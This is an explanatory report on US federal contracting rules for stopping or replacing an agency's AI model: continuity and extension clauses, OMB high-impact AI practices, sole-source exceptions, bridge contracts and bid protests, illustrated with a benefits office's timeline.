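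In a crisis, the contractor must perform the listed services as the contracting officer directs, regardless of the other clauses. If it expects to fall short, it must warn the government quickly and use its best efforts to help keep operations going. It must also take part in exercises when the officer asks. The contractor can recover its extra costs through a negotiated price adjustment, but it must record them separately and normally give notice of them within 90 days of the officer's direction.

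The clause does not limit how long the contractor must continue. Under a companion provision, 252.237-7024, each bidder must submit a plan to continue the service for up to 30 days or until normal operations can resume, and the winner's plan becomes part of the contract. The contractor may therefore have to provide the service for longer than its plan covers.

The FAR rewrite left both texts in place. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* for Part 237, effective 1 February 2026, kept the clause with its 2010 wording, so defense contracting officers could still use it when the order to drop Claude came later that month.

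For an AI model, the clause has one clear advantage over the standard commercial terms. The contractor must pass it on to subcontractors that provide the essential services, so it can reach a developer that has no contract with the government. But there are several gaps:

- The clause does not define a crisis. A supplier could argue that the government's own decision to remove it does not count as one.
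- The duty lasts only as long as the contract. An officer who terminates the whole contract also gives up the right to demand continued service, so it would be safer to end the nonessential parts first.
- It may not apply to commercial services. Officers must put the clause in service contracts that support mission-essential functions, but the instruction does not mention commercial purchases. The instructions for several other clauses in the same document do, including one on finding homes for retired working dogs.

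The clause does not entitle the supplier to keep the work. During a crisis, the government may use its own employees, military personnel or other contractors for the same work. The Pentagon's exemptions for mission-critical uses of Claude went further, because they let users keep using the product itself.

### When an agency must stop using its own AI

OMB issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, in April 2025. It does not cover AI in national security systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each such use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

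1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Assess its likely impact.
3. Monitor its performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep humans able to oversee it and intervene.
6. Give affected people a way to appeal or seek a remedy.
7. Consult users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply and has no waiver. This duty applies to the use of the AI, so the contract stays in force.

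The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, in coordination with other officials. The officer must first find in writing, after a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

Allowing waivers to protect critical operations gives agencies a reason not to build fallbacks. An agency without one can argue much more easily that switching off its model would disrupt critical work than an agency whose staff could take over tomorrow. OMB could fix this by requiring a tested fallback, or at least a deadline for building one, before any such waiver takes effect. A waiver lifts only the memorandum's requirements, so an agency could not use one to keep a model that the President had ordered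 it to drop.

At the benefits office, the summaries of claim files are probably high-impact, because a busy caseworker may decide a claim from the summary alone. A letter the model drafts after the caseworker has decided is less likely to be high-impact. The office would therefore find the summaries hardest to give up, but they are also the use it has the clearest duty to stop if safeguards fall short.

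### Sorting the benefits office's uses

Suppose the benefits office receives 60,000 claims a month, including 6,000 emergency claims from people who cannot afford food or rent. The office must decide emergency claims within five days and the others within 60. Its 400 caseworkers each have 150 hours a month for claims, and a claim takes one hour with the model or an hour and a half without it.

If an order to stop arrives on 27 February 2026, the office could sort its uses like this:

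| Use of the model | Effect of stopping today | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying internal notes | Staff spend a little longer on them | Stop today, with no fallback |
| Drafting routine letters | Caseworkers return to templates | Stop today, after checking the payment rates in the templates |
| Summarising emergency claims | Some claims could miss the five-day limit | Stop today, and have caseworkers read these files first |
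| Summarising other claims | A backlog builds up | Stop today, and arrange extra staff time |
| Summarising documents in languages no caseworker reads | Nobody can decide those claims | Have translators ready before stopping |

Reading the emergency claims by hand takes 9,000 of the 60,000 hours available each month. In the remaining 51,000 hours, caseworkers can decide 34,000 of the 54,000 other claims, so the backlog grows by 20,000 a month. After about 102 days it reaches 68,000 claims, which is two months' work. New applicants will then start waiting longer than the 60-day limit, around 8 August, more than five weeks before the replacement model arrives on 15 September.

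To stay within the limit until then, the office would need to decide about 25,000 more claims by hand, which would take roughly 38,000 hours, or 14 hours of overtime per caseworker per month. At $75 an hour, the overtime would cost about $2.9 million, compared with $6.6 million to keep the old model for the same period. But decisions would be slower, and the office would have a backlog of about 108,000 claims when the replacement arrives.

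This plan depends on caseworkers who can still read a file quickly. If half of them joined after the office started using the model and need three hours for each claim, the office will start missing the 60-day limit around 15 June, even if its experienced staff handle all the emergency claims. The office would then need far more overtime, or a second model that its security staff had already authorised.

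Documents in other languages are a small part of the work, but staff cannot handle them by working overtime. If the order allows no delay, an emergency claim that includes a doctor's letter in Somali will reach its five-day limit on 4 March. The office needs a translator it can call that week, and should have arranged for one when it bought the model.

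## Getting help with the handover

Once an agency has decided which work must continue, it may need the outgoing supplier to keep the model running for a while, hand over files and settings, or both. The standard commercial terms require neither after a termination. Two optional FAR clauses, 52.237-3 and 52.217-8, can help, but only if the contracting officer put them in the contract.

### The continuity clause of 1991

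Under paragraph (a) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.237-3 Continuity of Services* (1991), the contractor accepts that its services are vital and must continue "without interruption", and that another company or the government itself may take them over when the contract expires. The contractor also promises to provide phase-in training and use its best efforts to make the transition orderly. Best efforts is a duty to try, so a bad handover is not by itself a breach.

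Paragraph (b) requires the contractor, on written notice from the contracting officer, to provide "phase-in, phase-out services" for up to 90 days after the contract expires and to negotiate a plan with the successor in good faith. The contracting officer must approve the plan, which covers how much help the successor needs, a training programme, and a date for transferring each part of the work. Meanwhile, the contractor must keep enough experienced people on the job to maintain the quality of the service.

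Under paragraph (c), the contractor must let as many of those people as practicable stay to help the successor. It must also disclose the necessary personnel records and let the successor interview the employees on site. If some want to change employer, the contractor must release them on an agreed date and negotiate the transfer of their benefits.

Under paragraph (d), the contractor recovers its reasonable costs for the phase-out period, plus a fee no larger than a proportionate share of the fee under the contract. That works for a company that bills for labour. But a subscription at $1 million a month has no separate fee, and most of the reseller's cost is what it pays the developer, so the benefits office and its reseller would have to negotiate a figure.

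The clause suits services that people perform. *FAR Overhaul*, which contains the current instructions for using it, gives the examples of work in remote places and work that requires special security clearances. Fermilab's *Clause I.92* has the same 1991 text in a prime contract connected with that physics laboratory, where a new operator could well want to keep the existing staff. A company that takes over from a language model's supplier has few employees to interview. It mostly needs files, software and settings, which the clause doesn't mention. Paragraph (c) could still help if the reseller had two engineers who built the link between the model and the claims database.

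The FAR rewrite did not update the clause. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2025), lists it among the clauses whose text is unchanged. The FAR Council's proposed permanent rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), describes its edits to the part on service contracts as simplification without substantive change.

### A version that covers termination

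The main weakness of 52.237-3 is the word "expires". A contract expires when its term runs out, so the clause may not cover one that is terminated early. An agency could argue that a clause about uninterrupted service should cover termination too, but the wording favours the supplier.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has its own version for federal employees' life insurance. Under OPM's *2152.237-70 Continuity of services* (2005), the contractor accepts that a successor may take over after expiration "or termination", including when the contractor terminates because OPM paid its premiums late. The phase-out can last ten months. OPM can pay extra for exceptional performance during the handover, when a contractor that has lost the work has little other reason to perform well.

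Even this version has a drafting flaw, because the paragraph granting the ten months counts them from when the contract "expires", while the payment paragraph refers to costs after "termination". The clause as a whole probably covers both, but an agency that borrows the idea for an AI contract should write "expires or is terminated" in every paragraph.

### Six more months at the old price

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.217-8 Option to Extend Services* (1999) lets the government require a supplier to keep providing "any services" in the contract for up to six months in total. The contracting officer can use the option several times, for example one month at a time. The supplier must charge the contract's existing rates, which can change only if the Labor Department revises prevailing wages. This prevents the supplier from charging more when the agency has no alternative. Because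 the option covers "any" services, the benefits office could extend the file summaries and drop the letter drafting, if the contract prices them separately.

Agencies mostly use this clause when a contract is ending and the next one is late, but they can also use it earlier. Taft's *When Can the Government Extend a Contract Under FAR* describes a board decision that let the government use the clause before it had exercised all its yearly options. An office that wants to leave at the end of its first year can therefore decline the next $12 million year and buy up to six months for $6 million instead.

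The contract has a blank for the notice period, and Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 17*, reminds GSA staff that they still must fill it in. One task order quoted by the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals allowed notice "within 90 days before the expiration of the contract". Whatever the period, the notice must reach the supplier before the contract expires.

In June 2017, the Navy tried to add a year to a contract for base services around Jacksonville, Florida, two days before the contract ran out. Fluor, the contractor, objected but kept working, and the board later ruled that the extra year was unenforceable. By then the Navy had also used 52.217-8 to add another six months. In August 2022, Administrative Judge Witwer decided in *Appeal of Fluor Federal Solutions, Inc* that this extension was invalid too, because the contract had expired on 30 June 2017. The government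 has to exercise the option before the contract expires, though the work may run past that date. Fluor was entitled to a price adjustment for those six months.

The Navy still got its services, because the disputes clause required Fluor to keep working while the two sides argued, but it lost the right to the old price because of its mistake. An office relying on the six months should check that it exercised every earlier option correctly, since one invalid option invalidates all later ones.

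The officer also has to meet several conditions before exercising any option. Schwabe's *Part 17* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, includes these:

- The option meets an existing need, and money is available.
- The price is fair and reasonable in the current market.
- The contractor has performed acceptably.
- The contractor has no active exclusion record in the government's System for Award Management.
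- The agency evaluated the option when it first held the competition.

The condition on performance matters if an agency is leaving because the model is unreliable. An officer who has documented that the model invented payment amounts would struggle to certify that performance was acceptable, and should not be able to use the option to keep the model running. The exclusion check applies to "the Contractor". If the agency bought through a reseller, a record against the developer would not trigger it.

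Agencies can easily miss the last condition because they may not count the six-month extension in the price when they compare bids. One defense supplement, DARS's *5817.206 Evaluation*, requires officers to include the cost of the extension in each proposal's total price.

### Counting to 200 days

The benefits office needs 200 days to get its replacement ready. Suppose its contract ends on 27 February 2026, the office starts work on the replacement that day, and it may lawfully keep using the old model. The table shows how long each clause would keep the service going.

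| How the contract ends | Clause | Last day of service | Days covered | Days missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expires | Neither | 27 February | 0 | 200 |
| Expires | 52.237-3 only | 28 May | 90 | 110 |
| Expires | 52.217-8 only | 27 August | 181 | 19 |
| Expires | Both, one after the other | 25 November | 271 | None |
| Terminated at once | Either or both | 27 February | 0 | 200 |
| Terminated at once | OPM's wording, if it covers termination | 27 December | 303 | None |

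The office can reach 271 days only if the 90-day period starts after the six-month extension. A supplier could argue that both periods start on the original expiry date, which would leave the office 19 days short. Witwer's decision gives that argument some support, because it describes work under the extension as happening after the contract has expired. The purpose of a phase-out favors the office's reading, since a phase-out makes little sense while the full service is still running. The office could avoid the dispute by getting the supplier to agree in writing, before the extension starts, on a start date for the 90 days.

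After an immediate termination, 52.237-3 does not clearly apply, and there is no longer a contract to extend. The board has not decided in the Fluor case how a termination affects 52.217-8, but its reasoning about expired contracts seems to apply. The clauses therefore help least after an immediate termination, when the agency has had the least time to prepare. When a contract is due to expire, the office knows the date years ahead and could start looking for a replacement 200 days before it.

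If the office is ordered to stop using the model at once, the supplier might still owe it another 181 days of service that the office's staff are not allowed to use. The office could still ask for training and files under FAR 52.237-3, because the contracting officer approves the handover plan and can limit it to those.

### Giving notice now and ending later

The office might try to close the gap by sending a termination notice in February that takes effect on 15 September, when the replacement is ready. This is simple for a non-commercial contract, since the notice has to state an effective date anyway.

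Giving formal notice early is riskier under a commercial contract, because the supplier must stop work at once and its payment depends on the work done before the notice. A supplier that received notice in February and worked until September could reasonably worry about how the office would pay for those months. The two sides could settle this with a written change to the contract, or the office could tell the supplier its plans informally and send the formal notice in September.

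Either way, the office needs enough time left on the contract. If its contract year runs from 1 October to 30 September, it has about seven months left in late February and can reach 15 September. If the contract ends on 30 June, a later termination date gives the office only 123 days, and it would have to use 52.217-8 before 30 June to reach 15 September.

The delay also uses up most of the savings from terminating. The office would pay about $6.6 million to keep the model until 15 September. Terminating then would save the last half-month's fee, or $500,000. If closing costs were still $400,000, the office would save only $100,000 compared with letting the contract expire two weeks later. By terminating, it would also lose its clearest right to 90 days of help under 52.237-3, so letting the contract expire makes more sense here.

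A later date gives the office time but does not require the supplier to do anything beyond its normal service. The office still needs another basis for asking the supplier to export files or train a competitor's staff.

### What an AI handover has to include

A useful handover covers at least seven things. Who owns each one depends on the contract and the developer's licence, but the usual position is as follows.

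| Item | Who usually owns or controls it | What 52.237-3 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | The office owns what its staff wrote, and the reseller may own instructions built into its product | Best efforts |
| Fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt the model | The office owns its claim files, but the supplier may claim rights in versions it cleaned or labelled | Best efforts |
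| Logs of queries and answers | The office has the strongest claim, but the developer or cloud host often stores them | Best efforts, with no stated duty to keep or export them |
| Test sets, meaning sample files with correct answers | Whoever built them, unless the contract says otherwise | Best efforts |
| Connectors, the software that links the model to other systems | Usually the company that wrote them | Help from its engineers, but no right to the code |
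| Access permissions | The office decides them, and its administrators or the cloud host apply them | Transfer dates in the plan |
| User training | The office runs it, but the supplier may own the materials | Training for the successor |

The duty to use best efforts gives the office a decent argument that the reseller should hand over copies of the office's own files, but it does not transfer ownership of anything. FAR 52.217-8 does not require the supplier to hand over any of these items, but the office can use it to keep the accounts open while it exports what it needs.

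The office should export its logs first, because the developer may delete them after a fixed period or when the account closes. A claimant who appeals in October may need to know what the model wrote about their file in January. Logs also show which requests caseworkers make most often, so the office knows what to test on the new model.

Test sets can save the most time. If the office has 500 old claims with summaries that experienced caseworkers have checked, it can run the claims through the new model in a day and see where the model goes wrong. It should withhold some of these claims from the new supplier until the test, since a supplier that has seen the answers can adjust its product to match them.

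Prompts and connectors will need changes to suit the new model, which may accept requests in a different format, but an engineer can adapt an existing connector much faster than write a new one. If the reseller owns the code, the office may have to buy a licence to it. When a defense contract involves developing or modifying software, the service-contract rules that the Department of War adopted refer contracting officers to separate software rules for rights to the code.

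During the handover, the new supplier needs access to the right files, and the old one has to lose its access. If the office forgets a service account that the reseller set up for the old model, a company that no longer works for the government could still reach claimants' medical records.

The clause's "phase-in training" is for the successor. If another company takes over, this does not clearly include the 400 caseworkers who have to learn the new tool. If the office goes back to reading files by hand, the government itself is the successor and the caseworkers could ask for training, though the reseller may have little to teach them about assessing claims.

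#### Why the weights stay behind

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An agency that buys access to a commercial model normally gets no copy of the weights, because the developer uses the same ones to serve many customers and anyone with a copy could run the model without paying. Handover help under 52.237-3 does not expand the government's rights under the developer's licence.

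The new supplier would rarely want the old model's weights, since the office has hired it to provide a different model. If the government removed the old model because it was unsafe, a copy would have the same problem.

Fine-tuning a model on the office's own files can produce a small additional set of weights. The office has a better claim to these, but they usually work only with the original model. It makes more sense for the office to keep the fine-tuning data, which can help adapt another model, and have the developer delete the additional weights in case someone can extract claimants' details from them.

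There are two main exceptions. Some developers publish their weights, so an agency that uses such a model can move it to another host if the licence allows. And if the government pays a company to build a model for it, the contract can give the government the weights from the start.

### Where the help fails

Often the contract lacks the clause. The instructions require 52.237-3 only if the services are vital and the government expects difficulties during the transition. An officer buying what looks like an ordinary software subscription may expect none. *FAR Overhaul* defines a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's "time and effort", and a subscription mostly uses the developer's computers, so the officer may also doubt that it is a service contract.

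The rules have also been unclear about whether the clause belongs in commercial contracts. The FAR Council admits that many instructions leave contracting officers to interpret this, and its proposal would specify that 52.237-3 applies to commercial services. The rewrite removed a section on extending services. Koses expects advice on when to include 52.237-3 and 52.217-8 to move to the FAR Companion, a guide that is not part of the regulation, so an officer who reads only the regulation would miss it.

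Without either clause, the office has to negotiate for help, and the supplier knows the office's deadline. The office can offer to pay for a handover under a written change to the contract, or buy a bridge contract, a short award that usually goes to the existing supplier without competition. It would have a stronger position if it negotiated before sending a termination notice, while the supplier still hopes for more work.

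Another common problem is that the company with the knowledge is a subcontractor. At the benefits office, 52.237-3 binds only the reseller and does not require it to pass the duty on to the developer. The FAR Council's proposal would not add such a requirement. The reseller could make its best efforts and still fail if the developer refuses to export the logs. The defense clause on essential services, by contrast, also covers subcontractors. Newer data portability terms can also help if they bind the developer.

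The handover can also fail because the successor isn't ready. The outgoing contractor has to negotiate its plan with a successor, which it can't do until the office has chosen one. Even then, the successor has to wait for its security authorisation.

Suppose that authorisation takes the first 120 of the office's 200 days, and testing takes the other 80. If the contract expires on 27 February and the office has only clause 52.237-3, the outgoing supplier's help ends 90 days later, on 28 May. The new supplier cannot look at a real claim file until 27 June. Before 28 May, the office could have the outgoing supplier explain its connectors and train the new team on invented claims. But if a problem appears only in real files, the new team will find it at least a month after the outgoing supplier's duty to help has ended.

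## Buying a bridge or a replacement without competition

If the supplier's help ends before a replacement is ready, the agency has to pay that supplier to continue or buy a replacement quickly. Either purchase is faster when the agency deals with only one company, but the law allows that only for a short list of reasons.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires "full and open competition" by default, so any responsible company may make an offer. FAR Part 6 contains the detailed rules, and its current text, in *FAR Overhaul*, lists purchases it does not cover. An agency in a hurry should check these first. One is a change within the scope of an existing contract. If the benefits office's contract describes "a language model service", the office and its reseller could agree to swap in a different model. If the contract names the model, a rival company could argue that the swap is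 a new purchase.

GSA's schedule procedures count as competitive, so the office could ask several schedule vendors for quotes without having to justify an exception.

### The main exceptions

| Exception | Test | Time limit | When the agency must publish its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one responsible source (6.103-1) | Only one responsible company can supply what the agency needs, and nothing else will do | None | Within 14 days of award |
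| Unusual and compelling urgency (6.103-2) | The government would suffer serious injury unless it could limit the number of companies it asks | The time needed for the urgent work and a competition, up to one year unless the agency head finds exceptional circumstances | Within 30 days of award |
| National security (6.103-6) | Disclosing the agency's needs would compromise national security | None | Within 14 days of award, unless publication would create a security risk |

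Older decisions use the codified numbers for these exceptions: 6.302-1, 6.302-2 and 6.302-6.

The one-source exception is hard to use for a general-purpose language model, because several companies sell one. An agency can also use it for follow-on work if a new supplier would cause unacceptable delays or duplicate large costs that competition would probably not recover. For civilian agencies, this follow-on provision covers only major systems and highly specialised equipment. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard can also use it for highly specialised services, so a Pentagon office could make this argument for a model subscription more easily than the benefits office could. Pentagon officers must first post a notice to find out whether other companies could do the work, unless a senior official waives this step, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary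 Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6*.

Urgency is the more natural argument after a sudden order to stop. The test is injury to the government, "financially or otherwise", so the benefits office should describe its missed deadlines and overtime costs as well as the hardship to claimants. The officer can write the justification after the award if writing it first would unreasonably delay the purchase.

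The national security exception protects secrets about what an agency is buying, such as a model for a classified surveillance programme. A finding that the current supplier endangers national security is not grounds for using it.

Under all three exceptions, the contracting officer must still seek offers from as many companies as is practicable.

#### Who has to approve

The officer explains the decision in a document called a justification and approval. It names the exception, describes the market research, explains why the officer expects the price to be fair, and lists any companies that expressed written interest in the contract. It must also state what the agency will do, if anything, to remove barriers to competition before it next buys the same thing. An office that lists no steps will find its next justification harder to defend.

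The approval level depends on the contract's value, including all options. Congress sharply raised the dollar thresholds for defense contracts in December 2025, as McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA* describes. The FAR rewrite still has the older defense thresholds, but the June 2026 proposal would update them.

| Who approves | Civilian agencies | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Up to $900,000 | Up to $10 million |
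| Competition advocate, an official who promotes competition | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million |
| Head of the procuring activity | Up to $90 million | Up to $500 million |
| Senior procurement executive | Above $90 million | Above $500 million |

If the benefits office wanted to keep its old model for another six months at $1 million a month, its competition advocate would have to agree. At the Pentagon, the contracting officer could approve the same $6 million purchase alone.

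### Schedule and task orders

Agencies often buy by placing an order under a large contract that several companies already hold, and those companies normally get a fair opportunity to compete for each order. Under 41 U.S.C. 4106, a civilian agency can skip that competition if the need is so urgent that competing would cause unacceptable delays, if only one holder can do the work well enough, or if the order is a logical follow-on to one that the agency competed. Showing unacceptable delays is easier than showing serious injury to the government.

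The codified schedule rules, at FAR 8.405-6, have similar exceptions, with much the same approval levels and publication deadlines as Part 6. The section number will change if GSA moves these rules to the GSAR as planned. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* dates the Pentagon's revised schedule rules 6 March 2026, a week after the order to drop Claude.

The logical follow-on exception strongly favours an incumbent whose product the agency has customised. In 2011, GSA gave HP Enterprise Services, which it had hired to run a system that issued identity cards to federal workers, a follow-on order worth about $37 million. A competitor, XTec, protested, arguing that it could take over smoothly. In *XTec, Inc* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which decides many disputes over contract awards, sided with GSA. The agency and its customers had paid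 almost $7 million for 366 changes to HP's software, and GSA said a new supplier would have to repeat that work. GSA also worried that the cards half a million people already held might stop working.

An agency can use this exception only if it competed the original order, so it cannot keep adding follow-ons to an order that was itself a follow-on.

### Whether depending on one model counts as poor planning

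Under 41 U.S.C. 3304(e)(5), an agency may not skip competition because it planned badly. The current FAR repeats this bar at 6.103(b), along with a ban on skipping competition because of concerns about available funds.

The closest precedent for an agency that depends on one AI model is GAO's 2006 decision in *eFedBudget Corporation*. The State Department ran its worldwide budget system on software owned by a contractor, RGII. In 2000 the department had given up broad rights to the software in return for future improvements, which proved disappointing. Six years later it wanted to give RGII a new contract for up to five years without competition. GAO agreed that only RGII could do the work, because nobody else had a licence to the software. But it upheld a rival's protest because the department had no record of any steps to end its dependence. According to the rival, RGII had offered a broader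 licence in 2004 for less than $1.2 million. GAO recommended that the department compare the costs and benefits of buying more rights or finding some other way to hold a competition.

XTec succeeded with a similar argument in 2015. GSA had twice chosen XTec to take over the identity card system, then cancelled the competition and extended HP's order by up to two years. GSA said it had only just learned that its requirements were too vague, but it had described the custom connections missing from those requirements in its 2011 justification. GAO found, in a decision excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 6.301c*, that GSA had failed to plan and that ignorance would not have been a reasonable excuse either. In 2011 GAO had refused to consider XTec's planning argument because Part 6 does not apply to schedule orders. This time GAO relied on the statute, so an agency should not expect the schedule exemption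 to protect it from this argument.

Obvious mistakes can also count as poor planning. The Air Force once tried to hire bilingual advisers under an environmental services contract. When that failed, it claimed urgency, and GAO upheld the protests.

Other decisions are more lenient, requiring planning to be reasonable but not necessarily successful. In a 2016 case that Wifcon also excerpts, GAO let the Navy give an incumbent a bridge contract because the Navy had tried to fix a flawed competition, even though its fix caused new problems. According to SmallGovCon's *GAO*, GAO has also held that an urgent need generally does not count as poor planning if it arises because the agency is correcting a purchase after a protest.

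Relying on one model should therefore not be enough to fail the test. An agency is at risk if it knew, or should have known, that it was dependent, could have afforded to reduce that dependence, and did nothing. A sudden presidential order would help its case, because the order came from outside and the agency could not have planned around it. But a competitor could ask why the agency had no second model when several were on the schedule for very little money. If the benefits office's continuity plan listed the developer as an external dependency and the office did nothing, the plan would hurt its case much as the 2011 justification hurt GSA's. Records of a tested fallback, or even of a rejected budget request for one, would help.

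An agency's argument that it was surprised also gets weaker with time. The Army spent years trying to replace a nursing contractor in San Antonio, and by September 2017 it planned to give the incumbent a fifth bridge contract. It had promised to correct the competition within 120 days but missed its deadlines. The Army blamed retiring staff, other priorities and a growing need for nurses. The Court of Federal Claims rejected all three and ruled against the bridge, according to Inside Government Contracts' *A Bridge Too Far* (2018). An agency that still depended on a banned model after a year of temporary contracts would be in a similar position.

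Even when a competitor wins its protest, the old system may keep running. In the 2015 XTec case, GAO did not recommend stopping HP's work, because the government still needed the identity cards. It recommended a prompt new competition and payment of XTec's costs. GAO's 1996 decision on New Breed Leasing recommended that the Navy end the incumbent's contracts only after awarding competitive ones. These remedies make sense for the people who rely on a service, but they mean that an agency faces fairly mild consequences for planning badly.

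### Keeping the incumbent or bringing in a rival

An agency can use the same exceptions to keep an old model running or to replace it. An officer who wants to keep the incumbent can usually point to the cost and delay of switching. In *PTC Inc* (2018), GAO allowed the Air Force to reactivate software licences with the original developer without competition. GAO also accepted an agency's view that changing contractors midway through a complex project would put its schedule and budget at risk, according to PubKGroup's *Sole Source Award to Incumbent Is Reasonable*. These arguments get stronger the longer an agency uses a system, because its staff keep adding prompts, connectors and custom features.

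A bridge contract with the incumbent can still allow an early exit. GAO's *eAlliant, LLC* describes a one-month bridge with five one-month options, which the Navy justified in 2014 partly on the ground that the incumbent already had the necessary staff in place. With the same structure, the benefits office could stop paying for its old model within a month of the replacement being ready.

A contracting officer who wants to buy from a rival supplier without competition has to justify choosing that particular rival. The "only one responsible source" exception could apply if only one other model had the security authorisation the agency needs. Urgency is easier to show, but the officer would still have to request offers from the other suppliers that could deliver in time.

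Under FAR 6.102-1, the agency head or a designee can also exclude a source, such as the incumbent, and hold a competition among everyone else to establish or maintain an alternative source. One permitted reason is to ensure "the continuous availability of a reliable source". The agency needs a signed determination with supporting facts, but not a justification and approval. It could use this authority to buy a second model before anything goes wrong with the first.

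The Defense Department has extra shortcuts. If it developed a product under a prototype other transaction agreement that provided for follow-on production, it can award the production contract outside Part 6 once it meets the statutory conditions. Congress also widened the department's power to award follow-on production contracts for commercial services first chosen through a competitive review, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If the department had already tried several companies' models, it could therefore move to one of them quickly, which matters because the Pentagon later used several suppliers.

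### How long bridge contracts last

Bridge contracts are supposed to be short, but they can last for years. GAO's *Sole Source Contracting* (2015) examined 73 of them at the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Justice Department. Almost half were for professional management or information technology services. Of the 29 that GAO studied in depth, six lasted more than three years. One Army bridge for computer support was planned for 12 months but lasted 42 because the Army kept adding bridges.

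Delays in planning the next contract, inexperienced or overworked staff, bid protests and uncertain budgets all contributed, often in combination. GAO's sample was not representative, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how common long bridges are across the government. They do illustrate how short approvals can add up to a long total without officials noticing, since an official approving the latest bridge might not know about the earlier ones.

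The agencies had eventually awarded follow-on contracts in 26 of the cases. They awarded 23 of those competitively, which saved money in some instances.

GAO recommended that the White House's procurement policy office add a definition of bridge contracts to the FAR and, until then, give agencies guidance on tracking them. Both recommendations were still open in March 2025, almost ten years later.

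### How a protest can delay the switch

A company that objects to a contract award can file a bid protest with GAO. Under 31 U.S.C. 3553, the agency generally may not award the contract while a protest is pending. After an award, the agency must suspend the work if GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of a required debriefing (a meeting or letter explaining why a bidder lost). GAO has 100 days to decide. A company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims instead, but it would have to persuade a judge to stop the work because no automatic pause applies there, as PilieroMazza notes.

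The head of the procuring activity can override GAO's pause by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances will not allow the agency to wait or, if the agency has already awarded the contract, that performance is in the best interests of the United States. The agency must inform GAO, and the protester can challenge the override in court.

A pause usually helps the incumbent because the agency still needs the service and may buy a bridge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Bid Protests and Bridge Contracts* (2019) describes an agency preparing to justify a bridge only three weeks after a protest, long before GAO's deadline. The law firm argues the agency must have expected to need one and should have planned for it.

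Incumbents may therefore protest just to keep getting paid. In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to let officers withhold up to 5% of the money that an incumbent earns because of a pause. The incumbent would lose the withheld money if GAO dismissed its protest as having no reasonable basis, according to Taft's *FY26 NDAA*. The measure applies to the Defense Department, so it would not help a civilian benefits office.

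If the government has banned the old model, the agency cannot buy a bridge, and a pause could leave it with no model. That agency has a much better case for an override than one that could keep its old supplier for another 100 days.

### A calendar for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office's contract expires on 31 March 2026, and the office has a new contract for the same model ready to sign. On 27 February its department forbids the new contract but lets the office use the model until a replacement is ready. The old contract has no extension option, so the office needs a bridge contract to cover the gap.

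The office takes three weeks to get a justification approved and 60 days to hold a competition among schedule vendors. As in the earlier example, security authorisation takes 120 days and testing takes 80. The table compares three ways to arrange these steps. Its last row assumes that a competitor protests a week after the award, GAO takes the full 100 days, and the office neither overrides the pause nor starts any step that needs the new contract.

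| Step | Compete, then authorise the winner | Buy from one rival, then authorise | Compete while authorising two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to stop | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Approval of the bridge justification | 20 March | 20 March | 20 March |
| Bridge starts | 1 April | 1 April | 1 April |
| Replacement contract awarded | 28 April | 20 March | 28 April |
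| Security authorisation finished | 26 August | 18 July | 27 June |
| Switch | 14 November | 6 October | 15 September |
| Switch after a protest | 1 March 2027 | 21 January 2027 | 1 November |

Authorisation is the longest step, and its start date largely determines when the office can switch. Starting authorisation immediately brings the switch forward by 60 days and still gets the office competing offers, whereas skipping the competition brings it forward by 39 days. The security staff would have to review two models and throw away half the work, but the shorter bridge would save about $2 million. The plan also depends on both companies cooperating with a security review before either has won the contract. If another agency has already authorised one of the models, the staff may be able to reuse some of that agency's work.

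If the office bought from a single rival on the grounds of urgency, a contract awarded on 20 March 2026 could normally last only a year. The office could not use the new model on real claims until October, so it would get less than six months of use before it needed another contract.

The bridge would cost $5.5 million if the switch happened on 15 September, and $11 million if a protest delayed it until 1 March 2027. The later date would also leave only a month before the bridge's one-year limit.

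The office could save the most time by authorising a second model before receiving any order to stop. If that model won the competition on 28 April, caseworkers could start testing it the same day and switch to it on 17 July.

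## When the supplier wants to stop

A supplier may want to stop because it has found that its model is unsafe, objects to how the agency uses it, wants to retire an old version, or is running out of money. The benefits office can end its contract with a single notice and without giving a reason, but its reseller cannot end it this way.

### The duty to keep working

The standard commercial clause, FAR 52.212-4, gives termination rights only to the government (paragraphs (l) and (m)), though particular contracts can add an exit for the supplier. Only the government can decline an option, so a supplier that has priced a base year and four option years is committed for up to five years, or up to five and a half if the contract includes the six-month extension clause.

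If the two sides disagree, the supplier must "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is finally resolved. This duty is in paragraph (e) of the current text, which the Department of Energy reproduces, and in paragraph (d) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation as printed. Fluor had to keep working for the Navy in Jacksonville under a similar duty after it objected to the extra year. The supplier can claim money in the meantime, but it can't stop work to put pressure on the agency.

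The duty to proceed has a small gap. It covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, while paragraph (e) defines disputes as matters "arising under or relating to" it. A supplier could argue that an agency's breach merely relates to the contract, so the supplier doesn't have to continue. Stopping on that basis would be risky, because the supplier would probably learn whether it was right only afterward.

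Contracting officers can tailor much of the clause to match normal commercial practice, including the paragraphs on termination and excusable delays, but section 12.205 bars them from changing the disputes paragraph. An officer could therefore agree in advance that the supplier may suspend a dangerous model, but could not delete the duty to keep working during a dispute.

### Licence terms that GSA overrides

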